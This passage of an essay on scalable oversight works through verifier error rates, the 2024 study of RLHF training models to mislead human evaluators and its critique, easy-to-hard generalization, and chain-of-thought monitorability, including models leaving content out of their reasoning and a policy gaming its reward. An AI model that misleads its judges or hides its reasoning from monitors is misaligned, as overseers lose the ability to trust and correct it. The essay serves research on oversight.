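Out of 1,000 answers with p = 0.5, 500 are right and all of them pass. If a = 0.693, about 347 of the 500 wrong answers pass as well. The user's answer comes from a pool of 847, so the chance that it is right is 500/847, or 0.59. In general, as the number of answers grows, the accuracy of the chosen one approaches

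p / ( p + (1 − p) · a )

If a falls to 0.471, the limit rises to 0.68. These two values of a are the shares of faulty steps that a process reward model accepted before and after PRISM training. They are only illustrative here, because they are rates for single steps, and the rate for whole answers could be quite different. For example, a wrong answer may contain several faulty steps, any one of which might reveal that the answer is wrong.

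After the first few answers, generating more barely improves accuracy. With a = 0.471, nearly three quarters of all answers pass, so accuracy is within half a point of its limit by the fourth answer. Further answers only add right and wrong ones to the pool in the same proportion.

Agrawal and colleagues, who derive this limit, also offer a proof that failing right answers merely slows the search down, but it assumes that no wrong answer ever passes. If b is the rate at which right answers fail, the limit with both kinds of mistake is

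p(1 − b) / ( p(1 − b) + (1 − p) · a )

and it gets lower as b rises. PRISM raised b from 0.043 to 0.127 while it lowered a. Using both rates, the limit goes from 0.58 to 0.65 instead of from 0.59 to 0.68. The improvement survives, but rejecting good answers has a lasting cost whenever some bad ones get through.

By this formula, hard tasks need the most accurate checkers, because p is small. If only one answer in ten is right, a checker with a = 0.471 brings the chosen answer's accuracy to 19%. To reach 90%, it could let through no more than about 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 11% when p = 0.5. So a checker that is good enough for easy tasks can be nearly useless on the hard ones, where people most want help, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate.

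Real reward models give graded scores, so the limit is only a rough guide to them. The highest-scoring answer out of a thousand may be unusually good, or it may score highly because of a weakness in the scoring. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions still worked well, but this may not hold for other scorers.

### Training changes the pool

Selection draws on a fixed supply of answers, whereas training alters the supply. For the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model,

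odds of right over wrong = starting odds · exp( (score of right − score of wrong) / β )

Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which a correct step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong one scores 0.80. With β at 0.05, training makes the odds of the correct step 2.7 times as high. In another example, the correct step scores 0.40 and the wrong one 0.45, and training reduces the odds to 0.37 times their original value. Even with a difference as small as 0.05, training can help or harm, depending on which step scores higher.

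The rate a can also rise during training, because a policy learns to produce more of whatever passes. The policy that learned to answer every mathematics problem with one unobjectionable sentence is an extreme case. A person would have noticed this immediately. Training that produced wrong answers people accept would be more worrying.

### The 2024 experiment on misleading human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a model of human preferences. The model had to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and to write programs. People with limited time then judged whether its answers were right. After training, the model was no better at the tasks but better at convincing people. The rate at which evaluators accepted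 wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs.

Another group that set out to build on this work read the code and came to doubt the result. In the story task, the reward model had never received the story, so it could reward correct answers only by accident. The policy had received only the opening of the story, which GPT-4o classified as too little to determine the answer for about 88% of the questions. A policy in that position can't learn to answer correctly and can earn reward only by sounding right. When the group reproduced the training, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end.

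The critics then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70% instead of falling. With the new model and instructions but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy had already disappeared. They reran only one of the experiment's settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

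Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was deliberate because the experiment was meant to imitate real evaluators, who often can't read a long source to check an answer. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how much this experiment shows about that incentive in ordinary training.

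Scalable oversight has to deal with judges who can't see the evidence, so withholding the story from the reward model is reasonable. Withholding it from the policy is much harder to defend, because the concern is systems that have more information than their judges, and this policy had hardly any. The original experiment gave neither model enough information, and the critics' main rerun gave it to both. The most important case is a policy that has the story and a judge that doesn't. If accuracy rose in that case, we could conclude little about capable systems from the original result. If the policy could identify the right answer and still learned to argue for whatever the judge found convincing, that would be a much stronger warning than Wen and colleagues could give.

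### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

Suppose a model that judges science answers learns to mark down anything that contradicts the standard textbooks. On the Moon question, this rule leads to the same judgment as the annotator's reason, since the Earth's shadow explanation contradicts the textbooks. The two would also agree on nearly every other question that an annotator could settle. But at the edge of a field, a correct new result may contradict the textbooks, and the model would then reject it and could cite good sources for doing so.

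If such a cue and the real reason pick the same answer in 98% of checkable pairs, a judge that relies entirely on the cue will be 98% accurate on those pairs. If the cue and the reason agree in only 60% of the harder pairs, the judge's accuracy there will be 60%, and nobody could have predicted the drop from the earlier results. A conflict test could show that the judge relies on the cue, but only on items for which somebody knows the right answer.

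Experiments on whether supervision carries over from easy to hard tasks have had mixed but often encouraging results. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on the easier levels of the MATH competition problems and used them to score solutions at the harder levels. Using this method to choose among 1,024 solutions from a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set that included the hard problems, although humans had supervised only the easy ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Pretraining may explain much of this, since a model already trained on university textbooks may need the easy examples only to learn what kind of answer people want.

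Agrawal and colleagues report mixed results on harder problems. Using PRISM's scores to guide the search for a solution improved results on AIME 2024, whose problems are harder than most of PRISM's training problems. But the model the researchers started from became much worse at finding errors as problems got harder, with its F1 on ProcessBench falling from 81.8 on primary-school problems to 66.7 on OlympiadBench.

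| Test | Policy trained with original scores | Policy trained with PRISM scores |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school problems) | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the gain on these four tests is on the easiest one. The policy has only 1.5 billion parameters and may have been unable to solve the hardest problems under any reward, so this is not a fair test of whether better step scores help on hard problems.

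A drop in accuracy on harder items doesn't show that a cue has stopped matching the reason, either, because weak mathematics could also explain it. A judge that is only weak at mathematics should make more mistakes on hard items whichever answer the cue favours, whereas a judge that relies on the cue should make the extra mistakes mainly where the cue favours the wrong answer. None of these experiments separated hard items by whether the cue favoured the right answer.

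They also share a limit that better design cannot remove. The hard problems all had known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the results. These problems were hard for the model, or harder than its training data, but people could still check them.

### What written reasoning still shows

When people can't judge an answer, they may still be able to follow the reasoning behind it. Developers already depend on this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a common safeguard in which one AI system reviews another's actions and written reasoning to stop the second system before it does harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

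So far, the structure of transformers has given us a reason to expect written reasoning to be informative, at least on hard problems. Information passes upwards through the layers, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text at some point. A model that needs the text to reach its answer must therefore include at least some of the important information in it, though the text may still be incomplete or misleading.

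The argument applies only to problems too long for the model to solve without writing, and that limit is rising fast. AISI measured it with mathematics problems, rated by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best result from any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

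AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when told to, so it doesn't show how often they hide anything in ordinary use.

OpenAI's findings on monitoring models through their written reasoning have become less reassuring within a year. In December 2025, its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that had only actions and final outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning contained. By November, Wang and colleagues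 at OpenAI had studied how training affects this control and the ability to work without written reasoning, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that predict text better after pretraining can also do more without written reasoning, and some changes of architecture add to this. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

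draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with pretraining. If it holds, the loss of visibility isn't a side effect that developers can easily avoid, because predicting text better is what pretraining is for.

AISI had anticipated this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

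Most of this work concerns agents that carry out tasks, but it applies to judge models too. The case for trusting a judge's written assessment is that the verdict comes after it. But a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can presumably compare two short answers the same way, then write an assessment that played no part in the verdict. In stronger judges, the gap between the stated reasons and the actual basis for the verdict could therefore widen even as the stated reasons match the annotators' more closely and matching scores rise.

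Developers may be able to counteract some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's output. It needs no human labels, and because it uses no monitor, the model doesn't learn to please a particular one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing because of other training, and monitorability improved in all three. The extra stage also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that didn't have this problem.

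This is promising, but reasoning can predict an output perfectly without having caused it, so developers would still need to test a judge's stated reasons by editing the answers it evaluates.

### Two positions

Stronger models generally recover more of the annotators' reasons, and judges rewarded for matching those reasons have mostly given better verdicts and trained better policies, although one rerun found little benefit. Written reasons also exclude some rules that fit the verdicts but not the reasons, which should leave fewer bad rules that a model could carry over to harder tasks. Optimists therefore expect a judge that has learned to look for factual errors on easy questions to look for them on hard ones too, and to get better at it as models get stronger.

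Sceptics reply that all of this evidence comes from tasks that people could check. If a cue always agrees with the reason on those tasks, the results can't show which one the model used. A more capable model may also be better at giving the expected reasons without using them. The loss of visible reasoning makes this harder to rule out.

The sceptics are right that no amount of agreement on checkable tasks can prove what happens on the others. But the same is true of any method of supervision, including supervision by verdicts alone, so this point does not by itself justify giving up on collecting reasons. To make a stronger case, the sceptics need to show actual cases, preferably predicted in advance, in which a cue has a small effect on easy items and a large one on hard items. They also need to explain which cues behave like this, because otherwise no result could count against their position.

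Besides higher matching scores and better averages, the optimists need to show that training on reasons reduces reliance on a cue more than training on control rationales does. The reduction also has to hold as tasks become too hard for the annotators to judge, and after a policy is trained against the judge.

An experiment could provide evidence for either side. Researchers would choose a field where they can later check the hard cases with something more reliable than the annotators, such as proof-checking software in mathematics. The annotators would be able to follow only the easier problems, and would judge and explain those. Researchers would train one judge model on the verdicts alone, a second on the verdicts and the real reasons for them, and a third on the verdicts and reasons that fit the problem but did not determine the verdict. They would then test all three on conflict items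 of increasing difficulty, using the software to determine which answers were right.

Suppose a misleading cue causes each of the three judges to make 5 extra mistakes per 100 easy items. If the judge trained on real reasons still makes only 5 extra mistakes per 100 on the hardest items, while the other two make 25, the reasons have carried over to problems the annotators couldn't have judged. If all three make 25, the reasons haven't carried over, no matter how well the explanations from the judge trained on real reasons matched the annotators' on the easy items.
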